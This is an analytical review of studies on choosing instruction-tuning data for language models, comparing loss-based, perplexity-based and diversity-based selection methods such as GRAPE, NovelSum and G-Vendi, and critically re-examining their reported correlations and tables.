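Du and colleagues attribute very high base loss to a lack of exposure or to inherent difficulty. An example can also have high loss because its answer is wrong, written in an unfamiliar style, or only one of many equally good answers. For the question "What is the capital of France?", the answers "Lyon" and "Why, 'tis Paris, good sir" would both have high loss. The first is false, and the second mostly teaches a style.

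A trial fine-tuning separates some of these cases but not others:

| Reason for the high loss | Likely drop after a trial |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the pool's usual style | Large |
| The model lacks a skill that many examples teach | Large |
| The model lacks a skill or fact that few examples teach | Small |
| The answer is wrong | Small |
| Many other answers would be equally good | Small |

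Selecting for a large drop can therefore favour style. This matters because a model may need only a few examples to learn a format, as Raghavendra and colleagues found. Selecting for a small drop avoids that problem but selects both examples of rare skills and examples with errors, so someone has to check whether the answers are right to tell them apart.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that base loss alone is a poor guide to an example's value. They compared seven data selections whose average base loss ranged from 0.56 to 1.39. The fine-tuned models' average loss stayed between 1.06 and 1.09, with no steady trend. Seven selections based on the number of tags produced a similarly narrow range, from 1.06 to 1.08.

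### Datasets with lower perplexity

*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) found that the lower a base model's perplexity on a dataset, the more the model tended to improve after training on it. This is evidence against treating high loss, or high perplexity, as a sign that a model has more to learn from a dataset.

The project included 1,070 training runs. For the main comparison, the researchers trained each base model on ten datasets separately, using 1,000 examples from each. The datasets covered general chat, code, mathematics and older language tasks. The researchers reported results mainly for ten models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks.

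The abstract describes perplexity as a consistent predictor of improvement, but the results section makes the weaker claim of a clear correlation "in many tasks and models". Perplexity still predicted improvement better than the alternatives. Average text length correlated only modestly with improvement, and similarity in meaning between the training data and the benchmark had a correlation of 0.112, which was not statistically significant.

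These results compare whole datasets, so they don't show that low-perplexity examples within a dataset are better. With only ten datasets, other differences between them could explain much of the pattern. For example, FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, harmed performance on most benchmarks. Many of its examples are very short, and those in its knowledge section average 22 words. Training on such short answers may have taught models to leave out their reasoning, regardless of the answers' perplexity.

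Who wrote the answers could matter too. Alpaca and UltraChat, whose answers come from language models, generally improved results, while LIMA, which is mostly human writing, brought no substantial gains by comparison. Machine-written text may be easier for base models to predict, but it may also suit the benchmarks better for other reasons.

Harada and colleagues suggest that a model can make better use of data it already "understands". This fits the idea that fine-tuning mostly brings out existing abilities. They also found that, for three of the models, training on 20,000 examples gave no consistent advantage in accuracy over training on 1,000, which fits the same idea.

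### Answers that fit the base model

A stronger test keeps the requests the same and changes only the answers. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) did this in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, using a method called GRAPE. For each request, they collected answers from several sources, calculated each answer's probability under the base model, and fine-tuned the model on the most probable one.

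The paper's largest experiment used 350,400 requests from the published training data of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, two open model projects, and only answers that already existed. The table shows the average of six benchmark scores after training. The paper labels the least probable answers "Highest", apparently meaning highest perplexity.

| Training answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
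| Most probable for each request | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
| Random for each request | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| Least probable for each request | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
| All available data (1.58 million examples) | 33.2 | 26.9 | 42.4 |

The order is the same for all three models, with a gap of about five to six points between the most and least probable answers. The most probable answers also beat the full collection, which was 4.5 times as large.

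Wrong answers may explain part of the gap, since the researchers did not filter this data for correctness. But in a smaller experiment on mathematics, code and logic, they kept only generated answers with correct final results. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.5 after training on the answers it assigned the highest probability. It averaged 38.8 with answers from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest model they used, and 31.7 with three times as many randomly chosen answers.

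Selecting among answers can help even when one model writes them all, so choosing a better-suited writer isn't the whole explanation either. Zhang, Dai and Peng chose among ten answers per request from Qwen2.5-72B, and Mistral-7B fine-tuned on the chosen answers reached a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 28.1%. It reached 25.8% when fine-tuned on an existing set of Qwen2.5-72B answers.

Answer length could still affect the measurement. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so shorter answers tend to have higher probabilities unless the calculation corrects for length. The formula as printed does not include this correction.

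A close fit also isn't enough. The researchers fine-tuned a model, had it write new answers, and used them to train a fresh copy of the same base model. These answers should fit closely, but Llama-3.1-8B averaged 29.4 when trained on them and 36.8 when trained on the original dataset. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Mistral scored 18.2% after training on solutions from Llama-3.1-70B, while a fresh copy trained on the fine-tuned Mistral's solutions scored 15.9%. The researchers blame a loss of variety in the solutions.

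A request can demand a skill the model lacks even when the answer explains it in familiar words and steps. High loss on an answer could come from a hard problem or from awkward writing, and the average over all its tokens combines the two. The GRAPE results support reducing the part of the loss that comes from the writing. They don't imply that easy requests are best, and Zhang, Dai and Peng explicitly distinguish their method from those that use perplexity to choose requests.

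### Depth relative to a model

An example's depth depends on the model being trained. A model that always solves problems like the cubic learns nothing new from it, and a model that can't yet do basic algebra may also learn little. Ren and colleagues saw something similar with long mathematical solutions, which helped a large model but did little for a small one or made it worse.

A model's existing knowledge also affects how well it answers factual questions after fine-tuning. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, results varied by more than 12% depending on how well the model had already learned the material in its fine-tuning data. Harada and colleagues found that two datasets could complement each other in one model but bring no such benefit, or even conflict, in another.

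A depth score applies to the model used to calculate it, and whether it carries over to another model needs testing. Wu and colleagues describe their selection method as model-agnostic. They estimated depth with Llama-3-8B, then fine-tuned both that model and Qwen2-7B on the selected examples. A score is more likely to carry over between two general models of similar size, like these, than between the large and small models that Ren and colleagues compared.

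## Which diversity measures predict how well the trained model does?

The recent measures with the best record are NovelSum, for predicting judged chat quality, and G-Vendi, for predicting accuracy in mathematics and language inference. Their reported correlations with test results are about 0.9 or higher, but researchers got these figures using instruction sets they had deliberately made very repetitive or very varied. It is much less certain that either measure can identify the best of several reasonable sets, which is the choice a developer usually faces.

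In most of these studies, researchers build many instruction sets of equal size, calculate each diversity measure for every set, fine-tune the same base model on each set, and correlate the measures with the models' test results.

### Eleven measures on 53 instruction sets

Yang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison for chat. They built 53 sets of 10,000 examples, mostly from a pool of 396,000 examples that combined WizardLM, ShareGPT and UltraChat. To vary the diversity, they built the sets in several ways:

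- **Random:** examples drawn by chance from the whole pool.
- **K-means:** an equal number of examples from each cluster of embeddings.
- **K-Center-Greedy:** at each step, the example farthest from everything already chosen.
- **Repr Filter:** random examples, skipping any that are too similar to one already chosen.
- **QDIT:** at each step, the example that most increases facility location.
- **Farthest:** the examples with the largest total distance to the rest of the pool.
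- **Duplicates:** between 1 and 5,000 distinct examples, copied until the set was full.
- **Single source:** random examples from just one public dataset, including two from outside the pool, Alpaca and Dolly.

They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each set and had GPT-4 judge the models on AlpacaEval, with the correction for length, and on MT-Bench. They converted both results to standard deviations above or below the average and added them to get a combined score. For each diversity measure, they averaged its Pearson and rank correlations with this score. They repeated the experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B on 25 sets.

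| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| vocd-D | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Type-token ratio | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Log-determinant | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Mean pairwise distance (cosine) | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Vendi score | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Mean pairwise distance (Euclidean) | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Cluster inertia | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Radius (typical spread of the embeddings along each dimension) | 0.84 | 0.48 |
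| Cluster entropy | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The two vocabulary measures don't help predict performance, since good and bad sets have similarly varied wording. Every older measure based on embeddings had a correlation of at least 0.68 with the trained model's performance on Llama, but all of these correlations were lower on Qwen.

Facility location fell the furthest, from 0.77 on Llama to 0.08 on Qwen, where it was almost no help in predicting which sets would work well. Its values hardly varied on Qwen, and K-Center-Greedy had the lowest facility location despite having the highest combined score.

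Some of the facility location values for Qwen also look wrong. Sets of 1,000 examples copied ten times scored slightly higher than sets of 10,000 distinct random examples, although the distinct examples should represent the pool better. A calculation error may therefore explain part of the fall.

The choice of sets probably matters too. The Llama experiment included sets with only one or ten distinct examples, which almost any embedding measure would rank as the least diverse. The least varied sets for Qwen had 50 distinct examples. Leaving out such easy cases tends to lower a correlation even if the measure works equally well on both models.

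The older measures also gave low scores to some sets that trained good models. Distance measures underrated the K-means and QDIT sets, which contained many examples from crowded parts of the pool, while facility location and cluster entropy underrated sets of widely separated examples.

### How NovelSum works

Yang and colleagues designed NovelSum to avoid both mistakes. It gives each example a novelty score based on its distance to every other example in the set, then adds up the scores:

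novelty of i = Σ (1/r)^α · s^β · d, over every other example j

Here d is the distance between the embeddings of i and j. The rank r is 1 for the example closest to i, 2 for the second closest, and so on. With α = 1, the closest neighbour gets full weight, the second closest half and the tenth a tenth. This weighting therefore keeps distant examples from masking a near-copy.

The density s is 1 divided by the sum of the distances from j to its ten nearest neighbours in the whole pool. It is high in crowded regions, so the formula increases distances there. If the pool is four times as dense around one example as around another, distances to the first count twice as much when β = 0.5. This is meant to account for mathematics or coding problems that may have similar embeddings but still teach different things.

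The three earlier toy sets show the effect of the ranks. Suppose unrelated requests are at distance 1, copies are at distance 0, and the density is 1 everywhere.

- **Mixed set:** each of the four requests has novelty 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83, for a total of 7.33.
- **Paired set:** each request's closest neighbour is its copy, which adds nothing. The novelty is 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83, for a total of 3.33.
- **Lopsided set:** each of the three translations has novelty 1/3, and the equation has 1.83, for a total of 2.83.

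NovelSum therefore puts the sets in the same order as the Vendi score does. The extra ingredient is density, which the Vendi score ignores.

The results depend on both settings. The table gives the average correlation when one setting changes and the other stays at its chosen value.

| Setting | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen values (α = 1, β = 0.5) | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| All neighbours count equally (α = 0) | 0.55 | 0.51 |
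| Close neighbours count even more (α = 2) | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| No adjustment for density (β = 0) | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Stronger adjustment for density (β = 1) | 0.76 | 0.37 |

Yang and colleagues argue that NovelSum isn't especially sensitive to its parameters. With small changes, keeping α between 0.9 and 1.1 or β between 0.4 and 0.6, every correlation stays at 0.86 or above. But larger changes can make NovelSum worse than the measures it was meant to replace. On Qwen, for example, it does worse than cluster inertia if the density adjustment is removed or doubled in strength.

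The 0.97 figure may be somewhat too high, because it comes from the same sets used to compare these settings. On Qwen, the same settings work nearly as well as any others the team tried, which provides a partial check.

NovelSum worked best when its embeddings came from the model being fine-tuned. With embeddings from BERT, a much smaller and older model, its correlation with Qwen's results fell from 0.90 to 0.64.

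### Choosing examples by novelty

A measure that correlates with good results may not help produce them, so Yang and colleagues turned NovelSum into a selection method, NovelSelect, which repeatedly adds the example that is most novel relative to those already chosen. Choosing 10,000 examples from the pool took less than an hour on one GPU. The table gives averages over three training runs of Llama-3-8B.

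| Selection method | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelSelect | 78.1% | 6.47 | 1.55 |
| K-means | 75.5% | 6.33 | 1.32 |
| K-Center-Greedy | 75.3% | 6.33 | 1.31 |
| QDIT | 75.9% | 6.21 | 1.25 |
| Random | 75.5% | 6.18 | 1.20 |
| Repr Filter | 72.6% | 6.17 | 1.05 |

NovelSelect scored highest on both benchmarks. This is better evidence than another correlation, because the researchers raised NovelSum on purpose and the results improved. NovelSelect beat random selection by a modest 2.6 points on AlpacaEval. With 805 questions and a win rate near 75%, the standard error of a single test is about 1.5 points, though averaging three runs on the same questions makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

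The result also doesn't show that NovelSum is the right measure to raise. The NovelSelect sets had the highest mean pairwise distance, cluster inertia and Vendi score in the experiment, so all three older measures would have predicted the same winner.

### How much of the 0.97 comes from very poor sets?

Of the 50 sets that appear to enter the Llama correlations, 24 contain duplicates. The models trained on a single example copied 10,000 times had an average AlpacaEval win rate of 0.57% and a combined score of −6.36. The normal selection methods all had combined scores between 1.05 and 1.35. A measure can therefore correlate very highly with model performance largely because it separates ordinary sets from ones that nobody would use.

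A harder test is whether NovelSum can rank the ordinary sets. The main results table has five kinds of selection from the full pool:

| Selection method | NovelSum, Llama | Combined score, Llama | NovelSum, Qwen | Combined score, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.693 | 1.32 | 0.440 | 1.06 |
| K-Center-Greedy | 0.687 | 1.31 | 0.505 | 1.45 |
| Random | 0.675 | 1.20 | 0.408 | 0.87 |
| QDIT | 0.673 | 1.25 | 0.403 | 1.23 |
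| Repr Filter | 0.671 | 1.05 | 0.495 | 1.35 |

Yang and colleagues don't calculate a correlation for these five alone, but the table has the numbers needed to do so. On Llama, the rankings by score and NovelSum differ only in that QDIT and random selection swap places. Each is one rank out, so Σd² = 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − 6·2/(5·24) = 0.9. On Qwen, QDIT has the third-best score but the lowest NovelSum, so it is two ranks out. K-means and random selection are each one rank out, so Σd² = 6 and the correlation is 0.7.

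These are good results, but five points are too few to support much confidence. If the order were random, a correlation of at least 0.9 would occur about once in 24 tries, and one of at least 0.7 about once in nine. The Qwen figure also depends on which of the paper's tables is correct. The appendix gives QDIT a combined score of 1.00 instead of 1.23. The lower score fits QDIT's benchmark results better and would raise the correlation to 0.9.

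The same calculation for older measures shows that, among ordinary sets, NovelSum beats mean pairwise distance on Llama but not on Qwen. On Llama, mean pairwise distance and the Vendi score both have a rank correlation of only 0.1 across the five methods, well below NovelSum's. On Qwen, mean pairwise distance puts the five methods in the same order as NovelSum does.

Adding the Farthest sets and separating two versions of K-means gives seven points for Llama. NovelSum's rank correlation across them is about 0.74.

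### A problem with the single-source sets

The sets drawn from a single dataset widen the range further, but they also differ in ways other than diversity. For instance, company employees wrote Dolly, while ChatGPT wrote the answers in ShareGPT. Yang and colleagues assume that quality is similar across sources, and they used only one set from each source to limit the effect on the results if it isn't.

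The combined scores for these sets also don't match their benchmark results. On Llama, the Dolly set did slightly worse than sets of 50 examples copied 200 times, both on AlpacaEval (47.5% against 51.0%) and on MT-Bench (4.34 against 4.38). Yet the appendix gives Dolly a higher combined score than the copied sets, −0.14 against −1.35. On Qwen, the ShareGPT set had the best result on both benchmarks, but its combined score was 0.07, compared with 1.45 for K-Center-Greedy.

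For the other Llama sets, the combined score follows a simple formula almost exactly:

combined score ≈ 0.051 · AlpacaEval + 0.72 · MT-Bench − 7.12

Applying the formula to the single-source sets raises UltraChat from 0.86 to about 1.46 and ShareGPT from 0.83 to about 1.36, which puts both slightly above every selection method except NovelSelect. Dolly falls to about −1.56.

Across the twelve kinds of Llama set without duplicates (not counting NovelSelect), NovelSum's rank correlation is 0.94 with the published combined scores but only about 0.6 with the recalculated ones. The UltraChat and ShareGPT sets were two of the best, but their NovelSum scores were lower than those of most of the selected sets.

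The team may have put the single-source results on a different scale, or the appendix may contain the wrong benchmark results. The appendix seems to contain other errors, since it gives a combined score of 0.05 for sets of 100 copied examples, while the main table gives −1.35. Until someone repeats the experiment, 0.97 is best read as an upper estimate.

### Gradients instead of meanings

Gradients can be used to compare how training examples would change the model, whereas embeddings compare what the texts are about. An example's gradient has one number for each weight in the model, which describes how the loss on that example responds to a small change in that weight. Training on two examples with similar gradients changes the weights in similar ways, even if their subjects have nothing in common.

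Wang and colleagues, who introduced log-determinant distance in a 2024 paper, found that it was a useful predictor of model performance only when they calculated it from gradients. They fine-tuned Llama-7B on nine public instruction sets and compared each set's score with the model's win rate on AlpacaEval. The Pearson and rank correlations were both −0.85. A lower score means more diversity, so the more diverse sets tended to give better results. Scores calculated from embeddings did not predict performance usefully, whether the embeddings came from Llama-7B or from MPNet, a smaller model built to represent text.

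But the nine sets came from different sources, and the stronger ones tended to have answers from better teachers. The win rates also weren't corrected for length. In a separate experiment, the team compared ways of choosing 10,000 examples from Alpaca. Choosing for diverse gradients raised the win rate from 18% to 26%, but choosing the longest answers raised it to 39%. Answer length could therefore account for part of the correlation across datasets.

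Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, avoided both problems by taking all their sets from one source and testing accuracy instead of judged quality. Their measure, G-Vendi, applies the Vendi score to gradients:

1. A small model that has already learned to follow instructions, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, processes the example, and the software calculates the gradient of its loss on the answer. It then scales the gradient to length 1.
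2. A random matrix of +1s and −1s compresses the roughly half a billion numbers in the gradient to 1,024. This approximately preserves how similar any two gradients are.
3. The Vendi score of the compressed gradients is the set's G-Vendi.

The justification comes from an approximation for a small training step with learning rate η:

fall in loss on a test example ≈ η · (gradient of the training example · gradient of the test example)

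A training example helps with a test example if their gradients point in similar directions. When the developer doesn't know which tests the model will face, a training set with many different gradient directions is more likely to contain useful examples for each test.

### G-Vendi in 300 training runs

To test the measure, Jung and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct generate 1.5 million mathematics problems with solutions. It also generated 1.5 million examples of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

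From these pools they built 300 sets of 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 examples. Random samples all had similar diversity, so they also made low-diversity sets by gathering similar examples, high-diversity sets by sampling evenly across clusters, and mixtures of the two. They used both gradients and embeddings so that the sets would also vary on the older measures.

They trained Llama-3.2-1B on the mathematics sets and DeBERTa-v3-large, a text classification model, on the inference sets. For each task, they used seven out-of-distribution tests. They expressed accuracy on each test as a share of the same model's accuracy after training on the full pool, then averaged these shares.

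| Measure | Rank correlation, mathematics | Rank correlation, inference |
|---|---|---|
| Average perplexity | −0.63 | 0.60 |
| Entropy of two-word sequences | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Mean pairwise distance of embeddings | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Vendi score of embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Entropy of skills | 0.81 | not tested |
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |

G-Vendi did best on both tasks, even though its gradients came from a model one-fourteenth the size of the one that supplied the embeddings. It also beat skill entropy, which requires a large language model to label every problem. Perplexity was the least reliable measure because high perplexity went with worse results in mathematics but better results in inference.

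The advantage over embeddings is clearer in mathematics. If the team divided the 300 sets equally among the five combinations of task and size, each correlation comes from about 60 models. A correlation of 0.90 would then have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.84 to 0.94. That is much more precise than a correlation from five points, but the gap between 0.89 and 0.84 in inference could still be partly due to chance.

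The range of diversity is again wider than random selection would produce. But these sets contain no mass duplication, and the same model wrote every example, so differences in quality are less of a concern. The researchers warn that G-Vendi "is not a panacea" and can't fairly compare two datasets from different processes.

The choice of small model matters somewhat. On sets of 10,000 mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a correlation of 0.91, about the same as the original, while Qwen2.5-0.5B without instruction training gave only 0.77. In a smaller check, the researchers trained three models on five of the sets, and all three did better when trained on the more diverse sets. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap in accuracy between sets of the same size reached 25.4%.

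### Varied stories or varied reasoning?

Jung and colleagues also tested what G-Vendi detects that embeddings miss. They generated two collections of 100,000 mathematics problems, using prompts that each contained several example problems and a persona, a description of the kind of person the new problem should suit.

- **DiverseReason** used 10,000 example problems and only 100 personas. It had many kinds of reasoning but a narrow range of topics and wording.
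- **DiversePersona** used only 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. It had many topics but few kinds of reasoning.

They drew five samples of each size from both collections and trained a model on each sample. The table gives the averages.

| | DiverseReason | DiversePersona |
|---|---|---|
| **10,000 problems** | | |
| Out-of-distribution performance | 54.8 | 38.2 |
| G-Vendi | 63.2 | 51.9 |
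| Vendi score of embeddings | 22.0 | 24.5 |
| **50,000 problems** | | |
| Out-of-distribution performance | 63.5 | 42.1 |
| G-Vendi | about 104 | about 88 |
| Vendi score of embeddings | 30.8 | 31.2 |

Models trained on DiverseReason did much better than those trained on the other collection. G-Vendi ranked the two collections correctly, but the embedding scores ranked them in the wrong order. This error is clear with 10,000 problems. With 50,000, the embedding scores of the two collections differ by less than the scores vary between samples, so there is effectively no difference between them.

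A word problem illustrates why. It asks how many Pokémon cards three children have, given how their collections compare. Its nearest neighbour by embedding is also about collecting Pokémon cards, while the nearest by gradient is about lemons but requires a similar chain of steps.

Gradients may capture more than reasoning. They come from the answer's tokens, so they must also respond to wording. The solutions to the cards and lemons problems also open with almost the same sentence, and one of the published gradient clusters consists of age puzzles whose solutions mostly begin with identical words. Jung and colleagues chose clusters that were easy to interpret and say many others were not.

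### More diversity or more data?

On the out-of-distribution tests, models trained on 10,000 diverse examples often beat models trained on 100,000 less diverse ones. Size mattered more on the test sets of GSM8K and MATH, the two datasets used to seed the generated mathematics problems. Very low diversity still hurt performance there, but with 100,000 training examples, raising G-Vendi above about 40 didn't reliably help.

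This resembles the result from *Super-NaturalInstructions*, where adding examples per task stopped helping early only when the model was tested on unseen tasks. A developer who tests only on familiar problems may therefore see little reason to increase diversity.

Diversity can still matter on a familiar test when it starts out very low. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) compared seven synthetic sets of school mathematics problems, generated using different amounts of the GSM8K training data as seeds. The sets' diversity scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.973 with the fine-tuned models' accuracy on GSM8K. The model trained on the set with the most seeds did better than the one trained on GSM8K's own training problems.

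The seven sets differ only in their number of seeds, so any measure that rises steadily with that number would also correlate strongly with accuracy. The correlation supports using varied seeds, but it can't show that this particular measure is better than another.

### Generating what the set lacks

Jung and colleagues used their findings to design a way of generating new data, which they call Prismatic Synthesis. It repeats three steps:

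1. Group the existing examples into clusters with similar gradients. The number of clusters is 1% of the number of examples.
2. Show a language model several existing examples and have it write new ones.
3. Keep only the new examples that fall into the smaller half of the clusters.

Each round therefore adds examples of kinds that are still rare. For mathematics, the team started with 94,000 problems and grew the set to a million. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote three solutions to each new problem, and the team kept the problem if at least two of the final answers agreed.

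They compared Prismatic Synthesis with plain generation, which skips the filtering by cluster, and with persona-guided generation. Personas gave the best results below about 5,000 examples. Both alternatives levelled off between 50,000 and 100,000 examples, while Prismatic Synthesis kept improving up to a million. They tested the alternatives only up to 100,000 examples, so both may still improve slowly beyond that.

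The resulting 7-billion-parameter model, PrismMath-7B, averaged 75.3% on seven mathematics benchmarks. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from a 671-billion-parameter model, averaged 72.8% and scored lower on six of the seven. In natural language inference, a model trained on 515,000 examples from the same method averaged 74.3% accuracy, compared with 66.2% for one trained on a mixture of existing datasets nearly twice as large.

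The comparison with plain generation is better evidence about diversity than the comparison with DeepSeek's model. In the DeepSeek comparison, the problems, the teacher and the checking of answers also differ, and any of these could explain a gap of two or three points.

### Chat quality and capability

NovelSum and G-Vendi have predicted different kinds of performance. When testing NovelSum, Yang and colleagues deliberately left out multiple-choice tests because they thought these might favour particular subjects and match human preferences poorly. Their results therefore apply to GPT-4's judgements of a model's answers, and don't directly show whether the model became better at mathematics or code. Jung and colleagues, who tested G-Vendi, measured accuracy but did not test open-ended chat.

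One of the older experiments suggests that a single diversity measure may not predict both win rate and benchmark scores. Wang and colleagues chose 10,000 diverse examples from Alpaca and recorded the trained model's AlpacaEval win rate and its average score on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and languages.

| How they chose the examples | AlpacaEval win rate | Benchmark average |
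|---|---|---|
| At random | 18% | 21.6 |
| For diverse gradients | 26% | 21.7 |
| For diverse MPNet embeddings | 20% | 22.9 |

Diverse gradients mainly improved the judge's scores, while diverse embeddings mainly improved benchmark scores. The benchmark differences are small, and when the team repeated the experiment with UltraChat, a more varied dataset, the two methods tied on both measures. The first result is also the reverse of what G-Vendi's success in mathematics might suggest, so the advantage of gradients for capability may not extend to broad instruction sets.

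### Examples that help only in combination

A diversity measure describes a whole set, but many selection methods score one example at a time. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (Jiao and Xiong, 2026) shows how much scoring examples individually can miss. Its experiments cover pretraining and reinforcement learning on synthetic data, so the findings may not apply to supervised fine-tuning.

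The researchers measured the value of a group of examples by training a model with and without it and recording the change in loss on 128 reference examples. They compared this with the average value of the same examples when added one at a time. They chose groups with nearly the same average individual value, but drew some from a single cluster of topics and others from as many as 20 clusters. The groups' measured values varied far more than those averages did.

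Selecting data by group value also gave better models. After reinforcement learning with groups of 128 examples, average accuracy was 35.2%, compared with 33.5% for selection by individual value and 34.2% for random groups. In pretraining, all three methods did about equally well on multiple-choice tests. On tasks where the model had to write an answer, group selection improved on the starting model by 16.9%, compared with 6.3% for individual selection and 4.7% for random selection.

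About 70% of the 16.9% gain came from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. With groups twice as large, that advantage disappeared, and the overall improvement on written answers was 9.1% for group selection and 7.2% for random selection.

Jiao and Xiong also prove a limit on how far the average individual value can be from the group's actual value:

gap ≤ ½ · β · η² · σ²

Here η is the learning rate, β is a bound on the curvature of the reference loss, and σ² is the spread of the examples' gradients. If all the gradients are the same, the spread is zero and so is the gap. In the experiments, gradient spread had a rank correlation of 0.58 to 0.63 with the size of the gap, higher than that of any other diversity measure tested.

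This correlation is with the error in the individual scores, not with the accuracy of the trained model. A group with widely varying gradients may be much more or much less useful than its individual scores suggest.

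## Do coverage and depth together explain the results of fine-tuning?

Coverage and depth together explain a good part of the results in the experiments designed to test them, although coverage seems to matter much more than depth. The main evidence comes from *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Alignment via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the paper that introduced the 500-by-500 grid count and the depth score based on loss and tags. The team proposed a theory of what an instruction set teaches, tested it on 36 sets of equal size, and turned it into a method for choosing training data.

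### A set's value as a sum over regions

In the theory, fine-tuning on a single example lowers the model's loss on that example's answer by some amount, δ. Wu and colleagues argue that the loss also falls on other examples with a similar meaning, because language models generalise well. For instance, learning to solve one quadratic equation should help the model solve others.

They then divide the space of all possible requests into small regions. If one example improves the model throughout its region, a second one like it adds little. A region therefore yields about as much as its most informative example, and the value of the whole set is:

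value of the set = Σ over all regions (largest δ among the set's examples in that region)

A region with no examples contributes zero. Coverage determines how many regions contribute, and depth determines how much each contributes. The paper also divides the sum by the number of regions and turns it into an integral as the regions shrink, but this doesn't change how sets compare.

Suppose the regions are arithmetic, poetry and law. A set has arithmetic examples with drops of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, one poetry example with a drop of 0.3, and no law examples. Its value is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.7. Another arithmetic example with a drop of 0.3 would add nothing, while one with a drop of 0.5 would add 0.1. A law example with a drop of 0.2 would add 0.2.

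Coverage and depth together would explain shrinking gains in two ways. As a set grows, fewer new examples land in empty regions. Those that land in occupied regions help only if they are deeper than every example already there, which becomes rare. If a region's examples arrive in random order, the hundredth has a 1% chance of being the deepest so far.

### Which steps have support

The paper mostly asserts, rather than shows, that neighbours share the gain. It writes the claim as an inequality in which the average drop on the neighbours minus the drop on the example itself is less than a small number. As printed, this only rules out the neighbours gaining much *more* than the example, so it would still hold if they gained nothing.

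Wu and colleagues argue for counting only the deepest example in a region. They reason that if a developer can pick just one, the example with the largest drop should also lower the loss most on its neighbours. They also cite earlier studies, which found that a small number of instructions accounts for most of the improvement.

But this step is hard to reconcile with the idea that neighbours share gains. Suppose training on example A lowers A's loss by 0.4, and training on its neighbour B lowers B's loss by 0.2. If neighbours share the gain, training on A should also lower B's loss by about 0.4, twice as much as training on B itself, which is hard to believe. More likely, either the examples in a region all have about the same depth, so it hardly matters which one a developer picks, or the gain doesn't fully carry over to neighbours.

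The paper gives no argument for adding up the regions as if they were independent, and an earlier experiment suggests they aren't. *Beyond IID* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024), whose five authors all worked on the theory of regions too, studied how 29 categories of instruction affect each other. They built a base set with 1,000 instructions from each category, added 2,000 more from one category at a time, and fine-tuned Qwen-1.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on the resulting sets. They measured how much probability the models gave to reference answers in every category.

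For each pair of categories, they divided the effect of adding the first category's examples on performance in the second by the effect of adding the second category's own examples. A value of 0.5 for coding on mathematics would mean that adding a coding example improves mathematics test results half as much as adding a mathematics example. Many of the values were negative. For example, adding coding examples improved performance on mathematics and coding but hurt it on science knowledge and open-domain questions.

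In the theory, an example in an empty region can only raise the total, but in practice it may also lower performance elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues also removed categories one at a time and concluded that many others depend on mathematics and coding, so a region's value may depend on what else the set contains. Their categories are much wider than the theory's small regions, so the results don't show that close neighbours interfere. But the total covers the whole range of tasks, so interference between tasks as different as programming and general knowledge would still affect it.

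The theory also assumes that examples with similar embeddings teach similar things. Jung and colleagues' two word problems about Pokémon cards suggest that this assumption can fail, because the problems were similar in subject but not in reasoning.

### A regression on 36 subsets

To test the theory, Wu and colleagues used a pool of just under 2 million English instructions from public collections such as UltraChat, WildChat and MetaMath. They set aside a random 20% as a validation set and drew all their training sets from the rest.

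They divided the map of embeddings into patches and ranked the patches by how many instructions each contained. They drew the narrowest training sets only from the most crowded patches, and made broader sets by adding less and less crowded ones. Within a set, they took the same number of instructions from every patch. To vary depth separately, they restricted the choice to different ranges of relative depth, which is an example's rank among its neighbours.

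In total, they built 36 sets of 20,000 examples, fine-tuned a model on each, and fitted this equation to the validation losses:

log(validation loss) = 1.554 − 0.011 · log(relative depth) − 0.141 · log(coverage)

| | Coefficient | Standard error | Change in loss when it doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | −0.141 | 0.030 | −9.3% |
| Relative depth | −0.011 | 0.004 | −0.8% |

Both effects are statistically significant and in the expected direction. According to the paper's text, the two measures explain over 70% of the variance, but the adjusted R² in its regression table is 0.674. With 36 sets and two measures, that corresponds to an unadjusted R² of about 0.69, so "about two thirds" is a fairer description.

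The estimated effect of depth is small. Since relative depth is a rank, it can't exceed 1. Moving from the 10th percentile to the top would lower the loss by 2.5%, about as much as increasing coverage by 20%.

If a set's value is the number of regions it covers multiplied by their average depth, as the theory holds, doubling either should have the same effect. But in the regression, the coefficient for coverage is about thirteen times as large as the one for depth. The way the team measured depth may explain some of this gap. They used ranks, which don't show how far apart the actual depths are, and random errors in a measure tend to shrink its estimated effect.

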